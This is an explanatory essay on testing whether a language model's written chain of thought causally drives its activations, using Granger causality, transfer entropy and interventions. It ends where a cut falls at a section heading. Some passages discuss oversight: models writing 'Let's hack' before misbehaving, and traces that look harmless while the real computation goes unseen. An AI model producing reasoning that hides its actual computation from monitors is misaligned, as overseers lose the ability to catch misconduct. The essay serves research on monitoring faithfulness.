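# Can Granger tests on activations show that a language model's stated reasoning drives its computation?

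## Reasoning text, activations and the claim to be tested

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Before answering a hard question, many current models write out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. While writing, the model also computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, that do not appear in the text. The trace usually looks like a derivation of the answer, so it is natural to assume that the model used it to reach the answer, which is a causal claim. One candidate test comes from economics, where Clive Granger proposed testing whether the past of one series improves the prediction of another. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) relays an objection from Judea Pearl, a founder of modern causal inference, that such a test captures predictive regularities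 but does not consider interventions.

### One step of generation

The unit of text is the token, a word or part of a word. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out what happens between one token and the next in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. The model first turns every token of the text so far into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it. The attention component assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, gathers information from their vectors in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the current vector. Later positions get no weight, so information runs forward along the text and never backward. The feed-forward component then transforms the vector at that one position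 and adds its own result:

vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

These vectors, one for each layer and token, are the activations. Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model that Jia and Mu (2026) examined in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, has 42 layers with 3,584 numbers in each vector, or about 150,000 numbers per token.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest position into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

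p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the sampling temperature. The software running the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores. Two candidates with scores 2 and 1 have probabilities of 73% and 27% at T = 1, and of 84% and 16% at T = 0.6; as T approaches zero, the draw becomes a plain choice of the top-scoring token. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, ran their experiments at 0.6 and limited each draw to the likeliest tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. The randomness matters for causal questions, because it puts something into the text that the preceding activations do not fix. Two runs from the same prompt can produce two different traces.

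The new token joins the end of the text and the cycle starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k), where the model M takes the whole text so far, S_k, and its output becomes the last token of S_{k+1}. Nothing else has to pass from one cycle to the next. The software stores some activations from earlier positions to save time, but the model could recompute them exactly from the tokens. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that a result reached in a late layer can travel through attention to still later layers at later positions, but can get back to the early layers only as a written token. A long enough chain of dependent calculations therefore has to go through the text at some point.

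### From a trace to two series

Each run of the loop yields a sequence of tokens and, in the same order, a sequence of the activations that produced them. Both sequences need processing before they can be analyzed statistically.

An analyst can represent the text by its individual tokens, but these are very fine-grained. The 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues collected from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on difficult mathematics problems averaged 4,208 tokens, or 144 sentences. The researchers worked with sentences and had a language model assign each one to one of eight categories, such as plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation and uncertainty management (which includes backtracking). This turns an average trace into a sequence of about 144 labels.

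The activations need far more reduction, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one chosen variable from them. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector by a learned matrix, adds a constant for each possible value of the variable, and picks the value with the highest score. Applying a probe at every token gives a series, such as the probability that the final answer will be option C. Linear probes on single tokens do not always work. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that they performed close to chance at reading the eventual answer from long traces by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. A probe that learned which of the tokens so far to weight most heavily did succeed. They ran it on progressively longer stretches of the trace to track the probability of each of four answer options.

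Some methods measure activations along a direction instead of training a classifier on the answer. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, defined a "safety" direction v as the difference between a model's average activations on unsafe and on safe requests. For each reasoning step s, they averaged the activations over the step's tokens to get h_s and recorded the cosine similarity cos(h_s, v). This gives one number per step, which can be paired with a text series that also has one entry per step. Other researchers use features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation vector into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found that such features persist over longer stretches of text in deeper layers, and that activations there resemble their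 own past for longer. Much of an activation series can therefore be predicted from its own past, without the text.

A probe's high score does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects, and it may not even show that the model computed that information. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) fed a model's own security analyses of computer code back through it and trained probes to detect whether an analysis contained a given reasoning step. The probes had AUC scores between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but classifiers that saw only the words did about as well. Since the analyses were part of the model's input, the probes may simply have been detecting the text.

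### Three claims about one trace

A small example makes it easier to say what "the text drives the computation" might mean. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave language models arithmetic problems of this kind:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

and the models answered with a trace in a set format. Slightly shortened, and with connecting words added, it runs:

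B = 2 + 3, so B = 5; A = 1 + B, so A = 6

The text series is the sequence of written tokens, and the activation series is the output of a probe that reads the value of A at each token.

The weakest claim is that the text predicts later activations. Across many problems that differ only in the second equation, the probe for A might settle on 6 soon after the model writes "B = 5" and on 4 soon after it writes "B = 3". An analyst could then use the text to forecast the probe, perhaps better than from the probe's own past readings. The forecast would work equally well if the written number had no influence on anything after it.

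The causal claim is that the later activations would have been different had the text been different and everything else the same. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace this notion of dependence to the philosopher David Lewis and give it a measurable form. Let m be some output of interest, x the input, and z an intermediate quantity whose natural value is z₁. The effect of z is

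m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where do(z = z₂) means that the experimenter sets z to z₂ from outside instead of waiting for that value to occur. In the example, the experimenter changes "B = 5" to "B = 7", leaves the problem alone, and lets the model continue. If the probe moves to 8 and the model answers 8, the written number influenced both. If they stay at 6, it influenced neither. The claim does need a named target. Replacing any token changes some activation, if only the vector for that token, so "the text causes activations" is too cheap to be worth testing until someone specifies which activations, or which value read from them.

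The strongest claim is that the stated content is the reason for the answer. If the edit does change the answer to 8, then the written value of B affects the answer. But the trace also presents a method, adding 1 to B, and the model might reach its result in another way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the sum 36 + 59. Internally, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

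Researchers call a trace faithful when its content matches what produced the answer, but they differ somewhat on what this requires. Barez and colleagues list four conditions. The steps must be causally relevant, so that negating one would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the steps and not on some other factor, such as a hint in the prompt. The trace must be complete, which means disclosing every critical cause, though not every internal operation. The reasoning must also be sound, although they qualify this condition because a model can accurately report bad reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues require that the activations encode the content of the step and that this encoding contribute to the output. Editing "B = 5" provides evidence about relevance and dependence but cannot show completeness. Jia and Mu, who made edits of this kind on a large scale, say their result measures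 how tightly the text constrains what follows, and they distinguish this from whether the text reflects the internal computation.

Faithfulness in this sense requires causation. However, a text can have a real effect without improving a forecast if the forecaster's other data already contain all the information the text would add.

### Two idealised models

Two models could both print the trace above word for word. In one, the text-dependent model, the activations at the end of the problem contain no value for A. The model writes "B = 5", later positions attend to that 5, and a 6 appears in the activations only after that. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to the board each time. Anything the person needs for the next round has to be on the board.

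The answer-first model works out 6 while it processes the problem. Its activations carry the 6 forward through attention, it writes presentable steps that lead to 6, and its last token copies the early result. Kudo and colleagues also describe this possibility, in which a model produces a fluent explanation to fit an expected format and then refers back to an answer it already had.

A reader cannot tell the two models apart from the text. A probe for A at the end of the problem can distinguish them, at least in principle, because it should do little better than guessing on the text-dependent model and return 6 on the answer-first model. Editing the written 5 to 7 also distinguishes them, because the text-dependent model then answers 8 while the answer-first model still answers 6. Prediction distinguishes them much less well. In the answer-first model, the same early computation produces both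 "B = 5" and the later activations, so unless the analyst has measured that computation fully, the written 5 can help predict activations that it does not affect.

On problems of this form, Kudo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B looked mostly text-dependent. Before the trace began, their best linear probe read the value of A correctly 17.9% of the time, with ten digits to choose from. After it began, the best probe reached 97.4%. For B, which takes a single addition, the figures were 50.5% and 100%, so the model had apparently done at least part of the work before it wrote anything. The low score for A is only limited evidence that the model had not yet computed A, since a linear probe can miss information that the activations encode nonlinearly. Eight other open models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, gave similar results. The pattern need not hold for every model on sums this short,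 and Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models become able to do more within their activations.

Most real cases probably lie between the two extremes. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which a model works out the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides 5 and 12. The model writes 16 for the longest side, but a few lines later it adds the correct value, 13. The written 16 did not determine the sum, although the step of working out the third side may still have helped. The task also matters. Jia and Mu found that the same model tended to ignore a corrupted step on easy problems and follow it on hard ones.

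### What overseers need to know

Developers read traces, or have other models read them, to catch misconduct before it does damage. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models have often written down what they were about to do, in blunt phrases such as "Let's hack". They give two reasons why this monitoring might work. A task may be too long for the model to complete without writing, so at least some of the planning has to pass through the text, or the model may tend to think aloud even when it doesn't need to. The first reason requires text-dependence. If a model is answer-first on the task, a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence that the computation behind it was harmless.

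Researchers sometimes assume, without testing it, that a model's reasoning trace is a true account of its computation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and estimated that 21.7% rested a central claim or a safety argument on this assumption. Among the 35 medical papers, 14 did. The assumption can also lead engineers to fix the wrong fault. In a hypothetical example from Barez and colleagues, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. The trace reads "no obstacles ahead", so the engineers debug the detection instead of the classification.

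## The Granger test and what a positive result establishes

A Granger test forecasts one series twice, with and without the past of a second series, and compares the errors. For a reasoning trace, the first series is a probe's reading of the activations and the second is the text. A positive result means that earlier text improves the forecast by more than chance would explain. Whether it means anything more depends on what other information both forecasts used and on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the two series alone.

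### Granger's definition

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, credit the idea behind the Granger test to a 1956 chapter by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in the memoir *Clive Granger*, recount that Granger was working with the cross-spectrum, a way of comparing two series frequency by frequency, when a paper by Wiener led him to his own definition. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, explained that the definition was needed because the cross-spectrum becomes difficult or impossible to interpret when two series influence each other. A language model's reasoning text and activations influence each other in this way.

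Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous time step, and U − Y the same information without the series Y. Let σ²(X | U) be the variance of the errors that the best predictor of X makes when it uses U. In Granger's sense, Y causes X if

σ²(X | U) < σ²(X | U − Y)

So Y's past must contain information that helps predict X and is available nowhere else. The definition assumes that the future cannot cause the past.

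Granger admitted that the use of U was "completely unreal". For practical work he replaced U with a chosen set of series, D, and allowed only linear predictors. He called this version "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D". A positive finding for one set can disappear when more series are added, and Hendry and Teräsvirta note that adding variables can also turn a negative finding positive. The words "in mean" restrict the test to the average level of X. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) points to models of changing volatility in which one series helps to predict the variance of another but not its mean. If expressions of doubt in a trace made the next probe readings more erratic without shifting their average, the standard test would not detect the effect.

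The definition also needs some randomness. In Granger's example, X_t = bt and Y_t = c(t + 1). The past of X predicts X perfectly, as b + X_{t−1}, and so does the past of Y, as (b/c)Y_{t−1}. Both prediction errors are zero, so comparing them cannot show whether Y causes X.

### Calculating the test

The usual working model is a vector autoregression, which forecasts each series as a weighted sum of recent values of all the series. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, writes it as

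z_t = Φ₁z_{t−1} + … + Φ_p z_{t−p} + e_t

Here z_t lists the values of all the series at time t, p is the number of lags, each Φ_k is a matrix of weights, and e_t is noise. Φ_k(i, j) is the weight given to the value of series j from k steps back when forecasting series i. If the model is correct, series j Granger-causes series i when this weight is nonzero for at least one lag. The test therefore checks whether the weights Φ_1(i, j), ..., Φ_p(i, j) could all be zero.

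Suppose an analyst splits a long trace into sentences. After each sentence t, a probe gives a score x_t for the answer that the model eventually reaches. The text series y_t is 1 if sentence t expresses doubt or goes back on an earlier step, and 0 otherwise. With two lags, the forecast without the text is

x_t = c + a₁x_{t−1} + a₂x_{t−2} + error

and the forecast with it is

x_t = c + a₁x_{t−1} + a₂x_{t−2} + b₁y_{t−1} + b₂y_{t−2} + error

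The analyst fits the two equations separately by least squares, so c, a₁ and a₂ can take different values in each. The full model has five parameters. Say that there are 200 time points and that the residual variance, the mean squared error of the fitted forecast, is 1.00 without the text and 0.80 with it. The squared errors then add up to 200 and 160. The F-statistic divides the improvement per added parameter by the remaining error per degree of freedom:

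F = [(200 − 160) / 2] / [160 / (200 − 5)] ≈ 24.4

If both text weights were zero and the regression's other assumptions held, F would exceed about 3.0 one time in twenty, and 24.4 less than once in a billion. The text clearly helps prediction in this invented case.

A small improvement can produce a high F, because F also grows with the length of the series. At 200 points, a 3% reduction in variance is enough to pass the 5% threshold. At 4,208 tokens, the average length of the traces Bogdan and colleagues collected, 0.14% would be enough. A model can also fit data well without forecasting new data well. According to Hendry and Teräsvirta, Granger was disappointed that researchers mostly ran his test on the same data they had used to fit the model, since he had meant it as a real forecasting exercise. For reasoning traces, such an exercise would mean estimating the weights on some traces and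 comparing the forecasts on others.

The econometrician John Geweke proposed a measure of strength that does not grow automatically with the number of observations:

G = ln(variance without the text / variance with it) = ln(1.00 / 0.80) ≈ 0.223

The measure is zero when the text adds nothing to the prediction. For a target with several components, Geweke replaces each variance with the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix, and Barnett and colleagues adopt this version. An analyst could use it to test whether the text helps predict the readings of several probes at once.

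Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, expresses the improvement as a reduction in uncertainty:

T = H(x_t | past of x) − H(x_t | past of x, past of y)

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a value remains given what comes after the bar. This definition does not require a linear relationship. If the series are jointly Gaussian (every combination of their values follows a bell curve), the entropy of a forecast error with variance v is ½ ln(2πev). Subtracting one such entropy from the other cancels the constants:

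T = ½ ln(1.00 / 0.80) ≈ 0.112 nats

which is half of Geweke's measure. Barnett and colleagues proved that this equality holds for Gaussian series in general, including those with several components. A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which would turn the result into 0.161 bits.

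A text series of zeros and ones is not Gaussian, so the equality is only approximate for real traces. If the full model's errors are Gaussian, the true transfer entropy in the example is at most 0.112, because no distribution with the same variance has more entropy than a Gaussian. Estimating the entropies directly avoids the Gaussian assumption, but it is difficult. Barnett and colleagues warn that simple methods that bin the data often fail to converge to the right value. In 2009 they also knew of no general formula for judging whether an estimate was significant.

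### What else goes into the forecast

The calculation above is a pairwise test, since it uses only the probe scores and one text series. In a conditional test, both forecasts also use the past of the other recorded series. The two tests can give different results. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) derives the transfer entropies for Gaussian networks whose connections are known. Pairwise transfer entropy is positive only for the real links when the series form a one-way loop, but when they form a branching tree, it also indicates many links that do not exist. Suitable conditioning removes these false links.

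For a reasoning trace, the analyst might condition on the difficulty of the problem, the position in the trace and probe readings from other layers. An ordinary regression can't condition on everything. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, using two lags of every activation value to forecast a single probe would require about 300,000 weights, but a typical trace has only a few thousand tokens. Elvira describes two ways to reduce the number of predictors. The lasso adds a penalty to the fit that pushes most weights to exactly zero. PCMCI first selects a small set of likely predictors for each series, then tests each link conditional on those predictors. Both methods can choose only among recorded series.

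Analysts can also test a group of series together. If the text series has eight sentence categories instead of one yes-or-no label, seven indicator variables represent it, and a block test checks whether all their weights are zero. This tests whether the text helps prediction at all, without a separate test for each category.

### When the result has a causal reading

Elvira's tutorial lists four assumptions behind the standard test: the recorded series include every relevant driver (causal sufficiency); the model has the right number of lags; the measurements are free of noise, averaging and gaps; and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances fade instead of growing. Real data often violate these assumptions, which can produce false links or hide real ones. The variances in Granger's definition also need to stay constant over time, and the series must not drift. A probe score that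 climbs from chance to near certainty during a trace fails the drift requirement unless the analyst models the climb.

Causal sufficiency matters most for the step from prediction to cause. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) calls it the "critical bridge" between the two. *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) proves a theorem that shows why. Under the paper's axioms, a series has a direct causal effect on a target if and only if it Granger-causes the target. The proof depends on replacing an intervention with an observation:

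P(Y | do(X = x), the rest of the record) = P(Y | X = x, the rest of the record)

The axioms allow this because they make the target a function of its direct causes, which are all in the record, plus noise that is independent of the record. When the two sides are equal, any difference in prediction is also a difference in effect. If a cause is missing from the record, it becomes part of the noise, which may then depend on X, and the two sides can differ.

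White and Lu (2010) similarly defined "structural causality" through the equations that generate each series. *Granger Causality in Extremes* notes that their definition also implicitly assumes causal sufficiency. *Linking Granger Causality and the Pearl Causal Model with Settable Systems* (2011) relates both Granger's and Pearl's notions of causality to direct causality, and disputes the view that the two belong to different categories.

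*Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (Eichler and Didelez, 2012) instead defines the effect of one series on another as the average value the second takes some steps after an intervention forces the first to a chosen value. The decision to intervene must be unrelated to anything that happened earlier or happens at the same moment in the other series, and it must influence the future only through the value it sets. Changing "B = 5" to "B = 7" in a trace seems to meet both conditions if the experimenter picks the edit in advance and leaves everything before it unchanged.

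In a system with enough series to satisfy these conditions, the absence of a Granger link from the candidate to the target implies that the candidate has no effect on the target at the next step. A link shows only that the candidate is "potentially" causal. To estimate the actual effect from recorded data, Eichler and Didelez use a version of Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires the recorded series to block every indirect route that could make the candidate and the target move together. If the criterion holds and the series are linear and Gaussian, a regression weight can be interpreted as a causal effect. If b₁ = −0.5 in such a model, writing a sentence of doubt where there would have been none would lower the next probe score by 0.5 on average. Geweke's measure does not give this number because it depends partly on how much the text varies. If sentences of doubt were rare, they could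 have a strong effect and still reduce the forecast error very little.

These conditions can hold without a direct influence. Elvira simulated a chain of five series, each driving the next, and hid the third from the analysis. The test then showed a direct link from the second series to the fourth, with an F-statistic that rose from 19.1 with 2,000 observations to 799.8 with 50,000. The second series does affect the fourth, but only through the hidden one, so the result is wrong only in treating the link as direct. A real effect of reasoning text on a late probe would nearly always be indirect in this way, because it would pass through many activations the analyst left out. But a hidden common cause can produce the same statistical pattern with no effect at all, and a longer recording does not help distinguish the two cases.

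### Pearl's ladder

Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who study the internals of language models should say which rung a claim belongs to. In their example, activations at some layer may predict whether a model refuses a harmful request, which supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing the activations changes refusals, that supports a claim about that replacement under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result extends to new ways of tricking the model. A counterfactual question concerns one case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt that did trick it. The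 answer does not carry over to other prompts without a causal model of how the parts interact.

The arithmetic trace from the previous section (B = 2 + 3, A = 1 + B) allows the same three questions about text:

| Rung | Question | What an answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the written values help to forecast the probe for A? | The text carries information about later activations |
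| Intervention | Does the probe shift, on average, when an experimenter changes the written values? | Edits of this kind affect the probe under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | In this trace, would the model have answered 8 if it had written "B = 7"? | The written value mattered to this answer |

A Granger test belongs on the bottom rung, association, however high its F-statistic. It is more demanding than a simple correlation because it respects the order of events and controls for the target's own past, but it uses only observational data. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next, and they find that the literature often describes associational evidence in the language of intervention or counterfactuals. The theorems about causal sufficiency are consistent with this rule because they reach the second rung by adding causal assumptions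 to the data, and their conclusions depend on those assumptions.

Economists accept this because they can seldom rerun an economy with one thing changed. Barnett and colleagues, who work in neuroscience, consider the method practically useful but say that only perturbing a system can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously. Anyone who has a language model's weights can perturb the model, so the Granger test is much less necessary here than in the fields where it was developed. It might still help researchers choose which of thousands of possible edits to try.

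### Uses on language models so far

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published Granger test from a model's reasoning text to its later activations. Mechanistic Validity, an online toolkit for checking explanations of neural networks, proposes a related test that uses depth in the network in place of time. Its *C07 — Granger Causality* takes the series from attention heads, the units that make up a transformer's attention layers. An earlier head Granger-causes a later one if its activation improves the forecast of the later head's activation beyond what that head's "own history" provides. A head probably has no such history. Head 3 in one layer and head 3 in the next have separate weights and share only an index number, so controlling for the target's past, which the test depends on, does little here.

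The toolkit's version for transfer entropy avoids this difficulty. Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* conditions on all the other components that could influence the target, repeats the estimate on many random subsamples of the data, and keeps the links that turn up consistently. Under the toolkit's instructions, users treat these links as candidates and confirm them by intervention. If transfer entropy is high but the intervention has no effect, they treat the link as a correlation without causation. Repeated subsampling helps filter out chance links, but it can't correct for a missing variable, because that variable would be missing from every subsample.

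*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* also uses Granger causality, but treats the language model itself as the forecaster. It equates next-token prediction with Granger causal inference and describes the transformer as a nonlinear vector autoregression with time-varying weights. It concludes that such prediction rests on temporal statistics and not on genuine logical reasoning. That conclusion is open to dispute, because the training task does not determine what computation the model learns to use. The paper's argument concerns how tokens depend on earlier tokens, and it does not test whether written reasoning affects the activations that follow.

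*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) compares a model's words with its activations. Dadfar prompted Llama 3.1 70B to make 1,000 numbered observations about its own processing and to invent vocabulary for them. For each of 50 runs, he counted words related to "loop" and measured how closely the overall size of the activation vector at each token resembled its size at the token before. The correlation between the two was 0.44. When the model instead described things like roller coasters and feedback systems, it used the same words nine times as often, but the correlation was only 0.05. This difference makes it less likely that "loop" words accompany this activation pattern wherever they occur.

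The correlation explains about 19% of the variation between runs. It doesn't show which came first, because each run contributes one word count and one activation statistic, both calculated over the whole text. The activation pattern might lead the model to write "loop", a repetitive passage might produce both, or the words might influence the activations that come after them. To establish even the order of events, Dadfar would need to keep the token-by-token series and test whether "loop" words improve the forecast of later activations within the same run.

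## What a transformer's known wiring implies for the test

A transformer's wiring is known, unlike that of an economy or a brain, so we can derive what a Granger test would return if it had unlimited data and could condition on every activation. The result depends on how predictable the model's wording is, not on whether the model uses what it writes.

### What each record adds to the other

Let R_t be the complete record of activations up to step t of the generation loop, at every layer and position, ending with the scores for the next token. The sampler draws the token x_t from the probabilities those scores give. The model then computes a new set of activations, r_{t+1}, from that token and the earlier activations it attends to:

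r_{t+1} = f(R_t, x_t)

where f stands for the fixed weights. Measured as transfer entropy, the text's contribution to a forecast of the new activations is

T(text → activations) = H(r_{t+1} | R_t) − H(r_{t+1} | R_t, x_t)

The second term is zero, because R_t and x_t together determine r_{t+1}. The first term is the uncertainty about r_{t+1} before anyone sees the token, and the draw is the only source of that uncertainty. So

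T(text → activations) ≤ H(x_t | R_t) = average of −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the probability of token i. The ideal score, in bits, is at most the entropy of the next-token distribution. It equals that entropy if different tokens always produce different activations, so that an observer could recover x_t from r_{t+1}. Older tokens add nothing, not even a number that the model copies into its answer 500 tokens later, because the activations at an old token's position are already in R_t.

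For the other direction, give the forecaster the prompt and all earlier tokens, and ask whether the activations help to predict x_t:

T(activations → text) = H(x_t | prompt, x_1, …, x_{t−1}) − H(x_t | prompt, x_1, …, x_{t−1}, R_t) = 0

An ideal forecaster could run the model on the earlier tokens and obtain R_t exactly, so the activations contain no information that the forecaster lacks. The Granger measure from activations to text would therefore be zero, even though the activations influence the text, since the model computes every token's probabilities from them.

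The derivation assumes fixed weights, exactly repeatable arithmetic and a random number for each draw that is independent of everything before it. For the bound to become an equality, x_t must also be recoverable. It can be recovered from the whole record unless two tokens share an embedding, because the record includes the token's embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer.

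In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the stronger result that, after any given text, different next tokens produce different vectors even at a single layer. This holds with probability one if the weights start from a continuous random distribution and training takes a finite number of gradient steps. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with matching vectors. Their recovery algorithm tries candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded vector, and it reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error.

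Noise could still make recovering the text from activations harder in practice. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no identical vectors in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, but the hardest pairs of prompts became harder to separate with longer contexts and lower-precision activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) attributes the remaining difficulty to the computation needed for recovery, since each set of activations comes from exactly one text. So, given the prompt, the text and the activations encode the same history, except that the text also includes the latest sampled token, which the model has not yet processed.

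### When the model always picks the top token

Under greedy decoding, the limit of zero temperature, the top-scoring token has probability 1, so the entropy is zero and the ideal test returns zero in both directions. Yet changing "B = 5" to "B = 7" in the arithmetic trace could change every later token and activation. The zero means only that the 5 was fully predictable from R_t. The test has the same defect in Granger's own example of two perfectly predictable series.

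Sampling temperature moves the score between these extremes. Two candidate tokens with logits of 2 and 1 have an entropy of 0.84 bits at a temperature of 1, 0.63 bits at 0.6, and nearly zero as the temperature approaches zero. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights or the effect that either token would have if the model wrote it.

### Surprise and relevance

Suppose that the text-dependent and answer-first models from the first section write the same traces with the same probabilities. The ideal test then gives both models identical scores at every token. The score from text to activations is the token's entropy, and the score in the other direction is zero. The answer-first model gets the full score even though it ignores the content of its reasoning, because it still computes a vector for each token it writes. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* reaches a related conclusion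 about the generated text itself, that Granger's inequality holds at every generation step as long as the next token depends on the prompt. Any working language model meets that condition, so we learn little about a particular model by finding that the inequality holds.

The test can do better by predicting only the probe for A, still conditioning on all of R_t. The score is then zero if the probe's next reading would be the same whichever token the model drew, and positive if the draw changes the reading. This version has a causal interpretation because sampling acts as a small randomised experiment. But the token's entropy still caps the score, so the score for the 5 in "2 + 3 = 5" may be near zero because the model gives that token a probability near 1. The test also misses the 5's effect if the probe responds several tokens later, because by then the 5 is part of the record.

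The cap means that the ideal test scores surprise, not relevance. An even choice between two filler words, such as "so" and "thus", scores 1 bit even if nothing later depends on it. A token that decides the whole answer, written with probability 0.999 against a single alternative, scores

−(0.999 log₂ 0.999 + 0.001 log₂ 0.001) ≈ 0.011 bits

which is almost 90 times less.

Measurements on real traces suggest that most of the text would score close to zero. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B work on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, at a temperature of 1, and recorded the entropy at more than a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the tokens and above 0.672 at a fifth. If those figures use natural logarithms, 0.672 is about 0.97 bits, and the decisive token above would fall in the bottom half. *Mitigating Overthinking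 in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) also found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest a closer connection between surprise and relevance. The high-entropy tokens in their data were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", which they call forks because the reasoning can go in different directions from there. The low-entropy tokens were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. They then trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but used updates from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-32B scored 11.04 points higher on the 2025 AIME after this training than after training on all tokens, while training on only the other 80% led to a marked decline.

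This is good evidence that many important choices occur at uncertain tokens, but weaker evidence that predictable tokens don't matter. Reinforcement learning works by comparing alternatives, and a digit that the model writes 999 times in 1,000 provides almost none, even if later steps depend heavily on it.

Most uncertain tokens are not important choices, either. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified planning tokens by their function in the solution. Most of them were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others only varied the phrasing or the calculation. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, give the example of a position where "company" and "company's" are both likely. To find decision points, they replace a token with a likely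 alternative, generate several continuations and count how often the final answer changes. Because they test only the positions with the highest entropy, their method would also miss a decisive token that the model was almost certain to write.

### Layer depth as time

The same reasoning applies when an analyst uses the order of the layers in place of time. No sampling happens between layers, so the complete set of vectors at one layer determines the set at the next. Anything else the analyst adds to the forecast therefore gets a Granger score of zero.

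This also affects the transfer-entropy procedure from Mechanistic Validity. If the components it conditions on include the token embeddings, the ideal score for any other component, X, is zero, even if X is essential to the model. The embeddings identify the text, which determines X, so X adds no information.

Leaving enough out of the conditioning set to make X informative can cause the opposite problem, an infinite transfer entropy. In *The problem of infinite information flow*, Bian and Bollt (2025) consider a variable whose next value is determined by its own state and another variable. If its own state leaves a continuous range of next values possible, the transfer entropy from the other variable is infinite. In one example, the next value is the fractional part of u + v; in another, it is the fractional part of 100(u + v). Someone who knows u and v to two decimal places can predict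 the first value closely but learns nothing about the second, yet the transfer entropy is infinite in both cases. An infinite transfer entropy can therefore indicate that an influence exists, but it can't be used to rank that influence against others. The model's text avoids this problem because its vocabulary is finite. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens, so each sampled token carries at most about 17 bits.

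Estimates from real data are finite because samples are limited. Mechanistic Validity's example command uses 40 prompts. Bian and Bollt suggest dividing the continuous values into bins, which allows comparisons between systems, but the estimates keep growing as the bins get narrower. Other analyses cover far less than a whole layer. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) estimated the mutual information between consecutive layers separately for each unit (one number in the activation vector). Some of that dependence must come from the architecture, because each layer only adds to the existing value.

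### Why practical tests give other answers

In practice, analysts condition on only part of R_t. They use one or two probes, a few labels for the text and usually a linear regression, and the test's result depends on what these leave out.

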